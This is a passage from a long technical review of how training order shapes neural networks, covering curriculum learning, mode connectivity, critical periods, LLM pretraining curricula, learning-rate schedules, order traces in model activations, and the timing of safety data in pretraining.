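A simple rule works for the early lessons in the bad sequence but fails later. While all the dots are yellow, up always means one key and down means the other, but for blue dots the answers are reversed. By the end of the bad sequence, nearly all the networks did well on the pairs they were then training on, but none scored above 65% on the full task. Later training on the same material did not remove the differences between the learners, as in the earlier example of a weight that starts on top of a hill.

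These networks were very small, however, and the lasting failure may depend on having few hidden units. In an earlier study, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that going from easy to hard helped small networks but gave no significant benefit to a deep one.

Strittmatter and colleagues then gave 200 people, 50 per sequence, 100 training trials each, followed by 16 hard test trials. In the ascending group, 60% of people scored above 65%, compared with 40% in the random group, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant. In the bad group, only 16% scored above 65% on the test, although 63% had done so in their last 20 training trials. Like the networks, people in this group seem to have learned a partial rule that failed on the full task.

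The ascending sequence also ended with the hardest trials, just before a test made up of hard trials, so recent practice may explain some of its advantage. The networks did much better after the random sequence than after the hard one, but people showed no clear difference. The experiment ended after the short test, so it is unknown whether people in the bad group would have stayed stuck.

Blocking therefore helped people in the gardens but hindered them with the dots. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest this is because the gardens have two independent rules, while the dots require people to combine colour and direction in a single rule. Another possible reason is that the dot lessons conflict more directly. People could use colour to tell which task applies, as they can with the garden, but yellow and blue dots require opposite responses to the same feature, while the rules for the two gardens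 depend on different features.

Other experiments also suggest that the relation between lessons matters. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues found that interleaving two tasks held people back more when the tasks had similar structures (*Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, 2025). Holton, Braun and colleagues found that similarity can also cause forgetting when one task follows another (*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, 2025). They taught 305 people where plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two locations. People then learned new plants, for which the angle was either the same or different by 30 or 180 degrees, and finally returned to the first plants. For each person, the researchers trained a neural network on the same trials in the same order.

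When the second task's angle was similar to the first's, both people and networks started the second task more easily but did worse on the first afterward. After a 30-degree change, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants, while after a 180-degree change they went back to the old angle. People showed the same pattern more weakly. Everyone learned the tasks in the same sequence, so the experiment measured forgetting, not order-dependence.

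Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", applied one angle to all the plants. They did better on plants whose winter location they had never been told, but they were more likely to apply the new angle to the old plants. "Splitters" learned each plant separately, which helped them retain the first task but gave them less help with the second. Networks with small starting weights behaved like lumpers, and those with large starting weights behaved like splitters. How much a network forgets over a sequence of lessons can therefore depend on its starting weights as well as on the lessons.

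## Small networks trained in controlled orders

Experiments with small networks come closest to the thought experiment, because two copies can start from exactly the same weights. They also take so little compute that researchers can repeat them many times and vary one condition at a time.

### Reversed lessons, then shared training

In the experiment described earlier, Mutlu trained pairs of identical networks on the handwritten digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, then trained both on all ten digits. Each lesson lasted ten epochs. In the shared phase, both networks received the same batches in the same order, and Mutlu cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients before it began. The networks had no batch normalisation, a common component that keeps running averages, which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list among the places where training history can persist. Any later difference between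 the two networks therefore had to come from the weights they had at the start of the shared phase.

In an earlier blog post, *Hysteresis in Neural Networks*, written under the name Ertugrul, Mutlu had stopped training after the first two lessons. Each network got about 99% of the digits from its second lesson right and 0% of those from its first. Both scored about 50% overall, so the totals didn't show that the two networks got almost none of the same digits right.

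Shared training removed most of this difference. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both accuracies were at least 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps, but at that point they still disagreed on about 3.1% of test images. The distance between their representations was measured as 1 minus the mean CKA of two layers, so 0 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

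The difference persisted in the five pairs that continued to 50,000 shared steps, about 128 passes through the data. It averaged 0.190 at the end, up from 0.153 after 10,000 steps, though five pairs are too few to establish that it was growing.

Part of the effect might have come from splitting the digits between lessons, because a network that sees only 0–4 learns never to answer 5–9 and has to unlearn this later. Mutlu therefore ran five more pairs in which both lessons contained all ten digits, upright in one lesson and rotated 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, but their representations still differed by 0.162.

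Another control tested whether the lasting difference came from units that switch off permanently. In a standard network, a unit whose summed input is negative outputs zero and passes back no gradient. If this happens for every input, gradient descent can't reactivate the unit, so an early lesson could disable it permanently. Mutlu replaced these units with "leaky" ones, which pass on 1% of a negative input, so they can always recover. After 50,000 steps, the difference between representations was 0.115 with leaky units and 0.155 with standard ones, and disagreement fell from 2.6% of images to 1.4%. The representations were closer with leaky units in all five pairs. This is suggestive, but if leaky units had no effect, all five pairs would still change in the same direction one time in sixteen by chance. Disabled units might explain part of the lasting difference, but most of it remained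 with leaky units.

The linear probes nevertheless showed that both networks held nearly the same information about the digits. This information may have been slightly easier to extract from one network. With only 25 labelled examples of each digit, the probes differed by about one percentage point, which could have been chance.

Mutlu's paper does not include pairs of networks that took the lessons in the same order and differed only in the shuffle within each lesson. Without them, it is unclear how much of the 0.139 difference comes from reversing the lessons. If two networks that both learned 0–4 first, with different shuffles, also ended up 0.139 apart, the reversal would have added nothing. That would still be order-dependence, because a shuffle is also an order, but it would mean that almost any change of sequence produces somewhat different representations, not that the first lesson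 has a lasting effect of its own.

The probe results hint that which lesson came first may affect the trained network. With 50 examples per digit, and with results averaged over five sets of starting weights for the probes, the probes did better on the network that had started with 0–4 in 15 of the 20 pairs. Random divergence should favour each order equally often. The average advantage was only half a percentage point, so if the order of the lessons caused it, the effect is small.

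### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how ordinary shuffling of the training data affects where a network ends up. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order. They varied when they made the copies to find out when the order stopped affecting the result.

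To compare two finished copies, they used the straight-line test described earlier, measuring the error of mixtures of the two sets of weights:

barrier = highest error along the line − average error of the two copies

The study counted the copies as having reached the same basin if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. It tested five standard image networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a much larger set of photographs (ImageNet).

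| Network | Images | Copies share a basin if made after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start of training, every network except LeNet had a barrier so high that mixing two copies' weights in roughly equal parts gave a network no better than random guessing. When they separated a little later, the same amount of shuffling no longer mattered by this test. Copies made later also had less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two networks and gave every copy a full-length training run. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the difference came from the state of the network when the copies separated, not from the shorter training.

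The figures in the table are based on error on test images. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any point the researchers tried. The copies also received different random alterations of the images, such as shifts and mirror images, so order was not the only difference between them.

LeNet also learned handwritten digits, so its result bears on the comparison missing from Mutlu's paper. If a digit network ends in the same basin even when the shuffle differs from the first step, reversing whole lessons may have a larger effect than shuffling. But the two networks had different designs and optimisers, and networks in the same basin may still differ in their representations or answers.

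Frankle and colleagues demonstrated the last point in an appendix, where they counted how many images the two copies classified differently. For full-sized networks, this count was unrelated to whether the copies shared a basin. Copies made at the start disagreed about as often as copies made after the network had settled. The copies' weights also stayed far apart. When two copies of ResNet-20 separated after 3% of training, the final distance between them was more than half the distance the original network moved over its whole training.

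Networks with most of their weights removed behaved differently. For a version of ResNet-20 with about 17% of its weights left, copies that separated at the start disagreed on roughly 1,100 of 10,000 test images, while copies that separated after the network had settled disagreed on about 350. Some of this drop came from better accuracy, since networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree. But disagreements also fell as a share of the maximum the error rates allowed, from 50% to 21%. A small network may be less able to give different answers within one basin, though the study did not test this.

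The basin test and the prediction test therefore measure different things. A barrier shows that linearly mixing the weights of two networks produces one that performs badly, which matters to anyone who wants to combine them. Disagreement on individual inputs is more direct evidence of whether two learners have the same world-model. By that measure, the early period of training mattered no more than the rest in the full-sized networks.

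### Changing a single weight

A new shuffle alters every remaining step of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked how small a change could be and still matter. They also copied a network partway through training, but the only difference they introduced was one tiny change to one copy's weights. Both copies then trained on exactly the same batches.

Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably left copies of ResNet-20 with a large barrier between them, even though they had received identical lessons. Equally small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern with a change of size 10⁻⁷, as well as disagreement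 between the copies' predictions.

One of the changes that Kwok and colleagues tried imitated an extra training step on a random batch, scaled down to as little as 0.01% of the size of the starting weights. Swapping two batches also changes the weights slightly, by an amount given by the commutator formula. A swap in the first few steps could therefore send a network to a different basin, although the researchers did not test this.

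A barrier might only mean that two networks have the same units in a different arrangement. The researchers tested this by rearranging one copy's units to match the other's, and the barriers did not shrink. The same method does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights, so it probably would have worked here if arrangement were the cause, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a better matching method would succeed. Copies with a higher barrier between them also had more different representations, as measured by a version of CKA, though even copies with no barrier had somewhat different representations.

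The barriers and the distances between weights did not grow exponentially during training, unlike the differences in weather models that the name "butterfly effect" brings to mind. The researchers don't have an explanation for the growth they saw.

Training was steadier when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start, when batches were larger, and when the network was wide and shallow. Combining the gradual start with the wide network helped more than either alone, but did not remove the instability. Sensitivity did not always decline with more training. When the researchers continued training already-trained networks on a new task, the image networks were generally steadier the longer their original training had been, but some language models became less steady.

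If changing one starting weight can produce a different network, then a difference between two networks trained in different orders is weak evidence that the order had a particular effect. A better test is whether the same order leads to the same kind of difference across many starting points. The probes in Mutlu's experiment gave tentative evidence that it does.

Networks that have separated stay apart during long training on shared material, even though they could seemingly drift together. Curved routes with low loss connect many solutions that have a barrier on the straight line between them. Di Carlo and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They found that these routes tend to get narrower away from the two ends, meaning that the loss curves up more steeply on either side of the route.

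A route between two networks can have zero loss along its floor and still be hard for training to follow if it is narrower in the middle than at the ends. Each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so a network never sits exactly on the floor. If its sideways distance from the floor has variance v and the curvature of the walls is h, its average loss is ½hv. With v = 0.01, the average loss is 0.005 at the wide ends, where h is 1, and 0.05 in the narrow middle, where h is 10. Training therefore pushes the network back to the end it came from. This could explain why 50,000 shared steps did not bring Mutlu's pairs together, but nobody has looked for such routes between those networks. The origins of barriers and straight low-loss paths remain poorly understood, according to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML.

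### Repeating the same order every epoch

In all of these experiments, accuracy hardly depended on the shuffle, but LeDoux found a case where the order determined whether a network generalized at all. The task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973, so that 9,000 and 2,000 give 1,027. The network, a small transformer, trained on 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs and was tested on a million others. Four copies started from the same weights and saw the same pairs once per epoch, differing only in the order of the pairs.

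| Order of the training pairs | Epochs of training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted in steps of 99, same every epoch | 487 | 99.5% |
| One random order, same every epoch | 659 | 99.5% |
| New shuffle every epoch | 5,000 | 0.30% |
| Sorted by answer, same every epoch | 5,000 | 0.01% |

The reshuffled network memorised all its training pairs but could not generalise to new ones. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer did not memorise them. Each of its batches contained only eight or nine different answers, and the next batch contained a different set, so each training step tended to undo the previous one.

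The successful networks solved the task with circles. Imagine placing each number on a circle, at an angle of

number × F / 9,973 turns

where F, the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. To add two numbers, a network can add their angles. Full turns then drop out of the sum in the same way that multiples of 9,973 drop out of the answer. On any one circle many numbers sit very close together, so a network needs several frequencies to tell them apart. Many different sets of frequencies would work.

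The order determined which set the network used. The first order in the table sorted the pairs by the remainder of their first number after division by 99, so the first numbers ran 0, 99, 198 and so on. The main frequency this network learned was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. On the circle for that frequency, a step of 99 covers 99 × 101 / 9,973 = 1.003 turns, so consecutive numbers in the sequence land within one degree of each other. In every epoch, neighbouring batches therefore contained numbers from the same part of this circle.

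Frequency 101 was the strongest in the network's weights by the third epoch. The network then added multiples of 101 by doubling, with 202 becoming prominent at epoch 21, 404 at epoch 39 and 808 at epoch 61. By the end, the 14 strongest frequencies all belonged to this series. The network with the fixed random order first settled on 2,205, but its strongest frequency at the end was 3,234.

This is the clearest evidence here that a particular training order can produce a particular feature inside a network. The step size of 99 exists only in the sequence, not in any single training pair. LeDoux repeated the sorted order with six seeds, each with different starting weights and a different sample of pairs, and the frequency 101 ranked first every time, even in the one network that stalled at 20–25% accuracy. Random divergence would not keep producing the same frequency.

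The two successful networks relied on different frequencies, but each was wrong on at most 0.5% of the test pairs, so they could disagree on at most 1% of them. The difference in training order changed how they represented numbers in this task but had little effect on their answers.

The gap between 99.5% and 0.30% calls for more caution because it comes from one author and one task. LeDoux ran the reshuffled condition with only one seed, compared with six for the fixed random order, all of which succeeded. Networks trained on this kind of task can start to generalise long after memorising the training set, so the reshuffled network might have succeeded with more training.

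A fixed order also keeps the same 256 pairs together in a batch in every epoch, while a fresh shuffle changes both the batches and their sequence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of which pairs share a batch from the effect of batch order. Keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their sequence would separate the two, but LeDoux leaves that to later work.

The advantage nearly disappeared when data were plentiful. LeDoux ran a smaller version that divided by 97 and trained on 26.5% of all pairs, with five seeds for each order. Both fixed orders took 230 epochs on average and fresh shuffles took 253. The gap widened with a tenth as much weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The sorted order then took 1,375 epochs, the fixed random order 1,206 and fresh shuffles 1,776. Order mattered most when the network had little other help from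 the examples and settings in finding the general rule.

Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case. LeDoux points out that any fixed sequence of these numbers contains some repeating pattern, and that any such pattern matches a frequency that can solve the task. The order of a collection of photographs or documents has no guaranteed connection to what a network needs to learn from them. A fixed shuffle of them might have a consistent effect that is useless or too small to notice.

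### How long early training leaves a mark

Other experiments changed more than the order of training, but they give some idea of how long the influence of early training can last. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based the experiments in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* on animal studies, in which poor vision early in life can do permanent damage. They trained an image network on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the switch came after the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp images.

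Networks that first saw the photographs upside down, or with the labels systematically swapped, soon caught up after switching to normal training. Starting with pure noise instead of photographs did less damage than starting with blurred ones. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because noise contains nothing to learn, whereas blurred images train the network to ignore fine detail.

Researchers traced the damage from early training on blurred images by measuring how strongly the network's output responded to small changes in each layer's weights. In a network trained normally, the middle layers mattered most. Blurred images made the network rely on its top layer instead. If training switched to sharp images early enough, the middle layers became the most important again, but after a certain point switching barely changed the pattern.

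A longer period of blur means more blurred images, so this experiment changed the data as well as the order. A second version came closer to changing only the order by giving every network 40 epochs of blur, but at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and late blur had little or no effect. The learning rate fell over time, so late blur also produced smaller changes to the weights. But critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

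Early training can harm a network even when the early data is similar to the rest. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams randomly split a training set in half, then trained a network on one half before training it on the whole set. It did worse on new images than one trained on the whole set from the start, and the gap grew as the first portion got smaller. The first half received extra training, so again the order wasn't the only difference. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a single basin, suffered no significant harm. That fits the earlier example of a learner whose output is a weighted sum, where further training removed the effect of order.

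In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer image network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how this affected final accuracy. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged.

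Other training methods nearly erased the gap. With Adam, an adaptive optimiser closely related to AdamW, it was 4.3 percentage points. With a standard recipe for such networks, which combines a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and random alterations of the images, it was 0.0, and accuracy was the highest in the study, at 94.2%. Whether a network's starting point has a lasting effect therefore depends much more on the training method than on the length of training.

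A network with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its output for input *x* is *abx*. If the right answer is always *x*, any solution must have *ab* = 1. When the steps are very small, gradient descent never changes *a*² − *b*². A network that starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 keeps a value of 4 and ends near *a* = 2.06 and *b* = 0.49. One that starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 keeps a value of 1 and ends near *a* = 1.27 and *b* = 0.79. Both now give the right answer, so no error remains to move the weights, and more training of this kind can't remove the difference between them. Weight decay can, because it keeps shrinking both weights, which also shrinks *a*² − *b*².

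By this reasoning, forgetting should depend on total weight decay, which is roughly the number of steps × the learning rate × the decay strength. In the image network, a total of about 0.94 still left a gap of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 reduced it to less than one point. Noise from small batches also erases the starting point, but it does so very slowly at low learning rates because its effect grows with the square of the rate. Das and colleagues present these totals as a guide for networks of this kind, not as a proven law.

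Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay make networks *more* likely to end in different basins after a tiny early change. This can be compatible with the result from Das and colleagues, who measured whether a different start leads to better or worse accuracy, not whether it leads to a different solution. A training method can produce equally accurate networks from all starting points that are still different solutions.

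The same distinction limits what the study of starting weights can show about order. The weights after a first lesson are the starting weights for the second, so whatever erases the influence of starting weights may also erase the influence of the first lesson. Mutlu trained without weight decay, one of the strongest known ways to erase that influence. With it, the networks in each pair might have grown more alike. But they already matched in accuracy, and Das and colleagues did not compare representations, so it remains open whether the usual training recipes would also make the networks' representations more alike.

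## Language models trained in a chosen order

Developers of language models choose the order of the training stages but shuffle the examples within each stage. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage with more mathematics, code and other selected text. Instruction tuning follows, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful answers more likely.

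*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes the full training sequence for a model with 7.4 billion weights. Pretraining began with about 1 trillion tokens, with web pages as the largest source, and continued with 3.2 trillion that included more code and mathematics. Three mid-training stages added 600 billion tokens and introduced increasingly long documents. Between 9% and 13% of the data in these stages came from pretraining, to preserve what the model had already learned. The developers then tuned the model on 4.9 million examples of instructions, reasoning and tool use, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general tasks.

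Pretraining usually goes through its text only once, so each document has a single position in the training order. The experiments with small networks instead repeated their data for many epochs.

### Sorting text by difficulty

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, varied the order of the text within pretraining. They trained Pythia research models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, each on 300 billion tokens from The Pile, a public text collection. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and used the same samples in every run. One order was random. The other three sorted the samples from low to high by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. They trained a model with 1 billion weights in only the random and verb-variety orders.

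Sorting the samples by how common their words were put those with rare words first. Many of these samples were computer code, and despite their rare words, samples with low word-frequency scores were generally easier for trained models to predict.

To test whether the curricula changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri measured 14 properties of the weights, such as their overall size, at points throughout training. They then sorted these measurements into five phases using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a history into a few recurring states. They fitted one such model to the smallest networks' runs in all four orders. All four orders shared the same phases but differed in how long they spent in each. If a curriculum had led training along a different route, that route could have appeared as a separate phase or a different path between phases. But five phases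 are a coarse description of the weights, and they don't describe what the model has learned, so two models could pass through the same phases and still learn different things.

The order made the most difference in small models late in training. Up to 60 billion tokens, the orders gave similar results. By 300 billion, the loss of small models trained in random order had started to rise again, as a few patterns came to dominate the layer that produces their predictions. The curricula largely prevented this. Reversing the verb-variety order removed its late advantage in accuracy, so the direction of sorting mattered too. The differences between orders were small in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights.

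Some effects were specific to one piece of grammar. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by an average of about 9 percentage points across the five smaller model sizes, but not at 410 million weights. Putting rare words first lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri used three seeds only for the two smallest sizes, so some of these differences may be no larger than those between two ordinary shuffles.

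Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source. Putting text with rare words first, for example, moved code and programming questions to the start, medical abstracts to the middle and general web pages to the end. Every run used the same samples, so the experiment is a fair test of order, but it can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

Larger models may still be sensitive to bigger changes in order. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that began with code, mathematics or another language later had a higher loss on English than models that began with English. This happened at all three sizes tested, from 100 million to 1 billion weights.

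The developers of the ZGCM-1 model sorted only part of their text. They were following up *Beyond Random Sampling*, in which Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens using six measures of difficulty. In a trial, the developers trained two models with 7 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each, with the same mix of sources. One received everything in random order, while the other received ordinary prose in order of increasing word complexity, with shuffled code and mathematics mixed in throughout. Word complexity is a poor guide to the difficulty of code. A two-line program that loads a file ranked among the most complex, while a program that builds a grid from tiles ranked among the simplest.

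The results are in bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last three columns are tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Order | Coding | Mathematics | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.99 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Sorted prose | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

Sorting the prose seems to have improved performance in code and mathematics, neither of which was itself sorted, and somewhat worsened it in general language. The coding gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the two models' coding tests did not use matched samples, and *ZGCM-1* treats that result as showing only which model was better. The sorted run also left out documents with extreme scores, most of them garbled, so the two models' training data differed slightly. The developers used the sorted order for the first trillion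 tokens of the real training run, but a short trial can't show whether the effects of sorting last through the trillions of tokens that follow.

### Which languages are easy to learn

These scores measure how well a model learned, but models trained in different orders could score equally and still generalise differently. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, tested this with 96 artificial languages that differed in seven choices about word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object. For each language, they trained three types of small network on sentences of three to eight words, either in random order or starting with the shortest. They then measured how well the networks predicted new sentences, including some with up to 20 words.

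If order had no effect, the languages that were easiest after random training would also be easiest after the curriculum. The correlation between the two sets of scores was often weak. It was 0.04 for LSTM networks on sentences of the same lengths as in training, and 0.28 for transformers on the longest sentences. Scores generally agreed more closely between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

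In the simplest type of network, for example, after random training, languages with the English order of subject, verb and object were on average the easiest of six basic types on sentences of nine or ten words. After the curriculum, they were the second hardest. Languages with the order object, verb, subject went from hardest to easiest, but the differences after random training had been small.

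These sentences were longer than any in training, so the training data did not determine how the networks should handle them, and the curriculum seems to have changed how they generalised. But order was probably not the only difference between the two groups. The curriculum's last stage consisted mostly of eight-word sentences and continued until the networks stopped improving, so the groups are unlikely to have trained on each length equally often.

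### How the learning rate changes the result

In most language-model training, the learning rate falls over time, so an example's position affects how far it moves the weights. A curriculum that saves the best text for last therefore uses the smallest steps on that text. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that this has hidden the benefits of many curricula. In their standard recipe, the rate fell from a peak of 0.003 to 0.00001, so with plain gradient descent the same gradient would move the weights 300 times less at the end than at the peak.

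Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly reduced the loss on unseen high-quality text. This advantage shrank, and eventually almost vanished, as the researchers made the rate fall for longer or to a lower value. The test text resembled what the sorted models had trained on last, so some of the advantage may come only from having seen similar text recently.

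Lowering the learning rate reduces the random jitter that each batch adds to the weights. Averaging the weights from several late points in training also reduces jitter, but without shrinking the steps. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, in per cent.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Constant, then falls | 50.6 | 50.3 |
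| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.9 | 51.0 |

These differences are small, and a lower loss didn't always come with a better benchmark score. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the sorted model had a higher loss than the unsorted one but a slightly better score.

Changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that tested when to introduce a fixed amount of mathematics. The main model, with 630 million weights, had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continued for another 21 billion. If the rate fell throughout this second period, the loss on mathematics was lower when the mathematics came in early, mixed with web text, but if the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked better. The best results came from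 keeping the rate high for some time after the mathematics began, then lowering it.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that adding more curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then. When the rate had been falling for most of training, the same change slightly lowered the score.

The earliest examples lose influence too, because weight decay gradually shrinks whatever they contributed to the weights. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the two effects in a formula for AdamW:

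share of step i = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of weight decay and T is the last step. Suppose training has four steps, and ηλ is 0.4 for the first three and 0.04 for the last. The steps' shares are then 0.14, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.04, and the starting weights account for the remaining 0.21. The third step has the largest share because weight decay has shrunk the first two steps' contributions more, and the last step had a lower learning rate.

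To test when in training good data should come, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models with 610 million weights each. Every model received 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of code-rich text, but the code-rich text came in a different tenth of training for each model. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. In those runs, the models predicted code best when the code-rich text came before the drop rather than at the end of training.

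The researchers could identify the best position by testing a finished model on its own training batches. The loss was lowest on batches from that position, even though all the batches came from the same mix of text. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes the same effect when the learning rate falls steadily to zero, with the finished model doing best on batches from slightly before the end of training. Sweeney's method predicts the better of two orders from gradients, while Bergsma and colleagues predict the best position from the learning rate and weight decay, with an adjustment for how far the model moves after each step. Both methods let researchers choose an order before training.

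### A record of when the model learned

A model's internal activity can also show when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a language model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. They kept the learning rate constant and reset the optimiser between sets, so the training conditions were the same each time.

The researchers used facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced each person's name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on each group in turn, for five epochs. They then asked the model what each invented name meant, using wording that had not appeared in training, and recorded its activity just before it answered.

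They averaged this activity over the people in each group and compared the six averages along the direction from the first group to the last. The averages lay in the order of training. The first and last groups help define this direction, so their positions are expected, but the four groups in between were also in order. The same direction put the groups in order in four separate runs with different invented names, including two that the researchers had not used to define it. They suspect that the original model already had this direction.

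Linear probes could also detect the order for individual people. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the people in two groups and tested it on the rest. Probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. Probes did no better than guessing when the model had learned all six groups mixed together from the start, or when it had not learned the facts at all.

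The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. Although this training didn't reward the model for keeping the groups apart, the averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs, and then changed little. In a version with more natural names and sentences, it fell from about 80% to 60%. Most of the trace therefore disappeared under shared training, but part of it seemed to last.

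It is less clear what the trace records. When the model trained on a group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end, which suggests the trace tracks the latest exposure rather than the first. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it toward that end. But after the mixed training, the model had seen every group equally recently, so recency alone can't explain why the original order remained.

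Krasheninnikov and colleagues also checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as stronger activity or greater confidence for recently learned names. They trained new probes on two groups of people matched on six measures of activity, and separately on groups matched on seven measures of the model's output. Matching the groups made little difference at most positions in the question. The effect also appeared in models from another family, and in a model with 8 billion weights the probes reached about 85% accuracy.

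The trace was much weaker for single facts. In another test, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions. Probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely. The lasting trace therefore seems to reflect when the model learned about a person rather than when it saw each sentence.

If this holds generally, two models taught the same groups in opposite orders would represent the same people slightly differently, even after long shared training. Mutlu's image networks showed a similar lasting difference. In the language model, the difference is small, since the plane that best separates the six averages accounts for only about 1% of the overall variation in the model's activity. It may also have no effect on ordinary answers. After extra training on the task, a model could identify which of two stages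 a new name came from with 80% accuracy, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no evidence that models use this information otherwise. They studied only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, so it is unknown whether pretraining from scratch leaves such a trace.

### When safety data comes

Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether starting earlier works better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals, and, for some models, a tag that marked harmful passages. They introduced it at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or not at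 all. Until then, the models trained only on text judged safe.

With standard generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest immediately after pretraining, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. Starting at the beginning was best for a method that drafts several answers at once and drops those most likely to lead to the harm tag. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals, the models that had started after about 20% were the safest under standard generation.

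The timing of the safety data also changed the models' representations. The earlier the data was introduced, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text using the model's activations, especially in models trained with the tag.

But an earlier start also meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing itself matters, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. This rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but a moderate amount might still work best regardless of when it comes. The probe results are even harder to interpret, because either earlier timing or more data could explain them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises the study as showing that earlier interventions produce more robust models, which oversimplifies its findings.

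*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which models saw the same safety data and the same web text near the end of pretraining, but in different orders. Preference tuning then made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. On all three tests of refusal, this drop was smaller in the models that had seen the safety data last. Those that had seen it first ended up close to models that had received no safety data at this stage. The experiment used three seeds.

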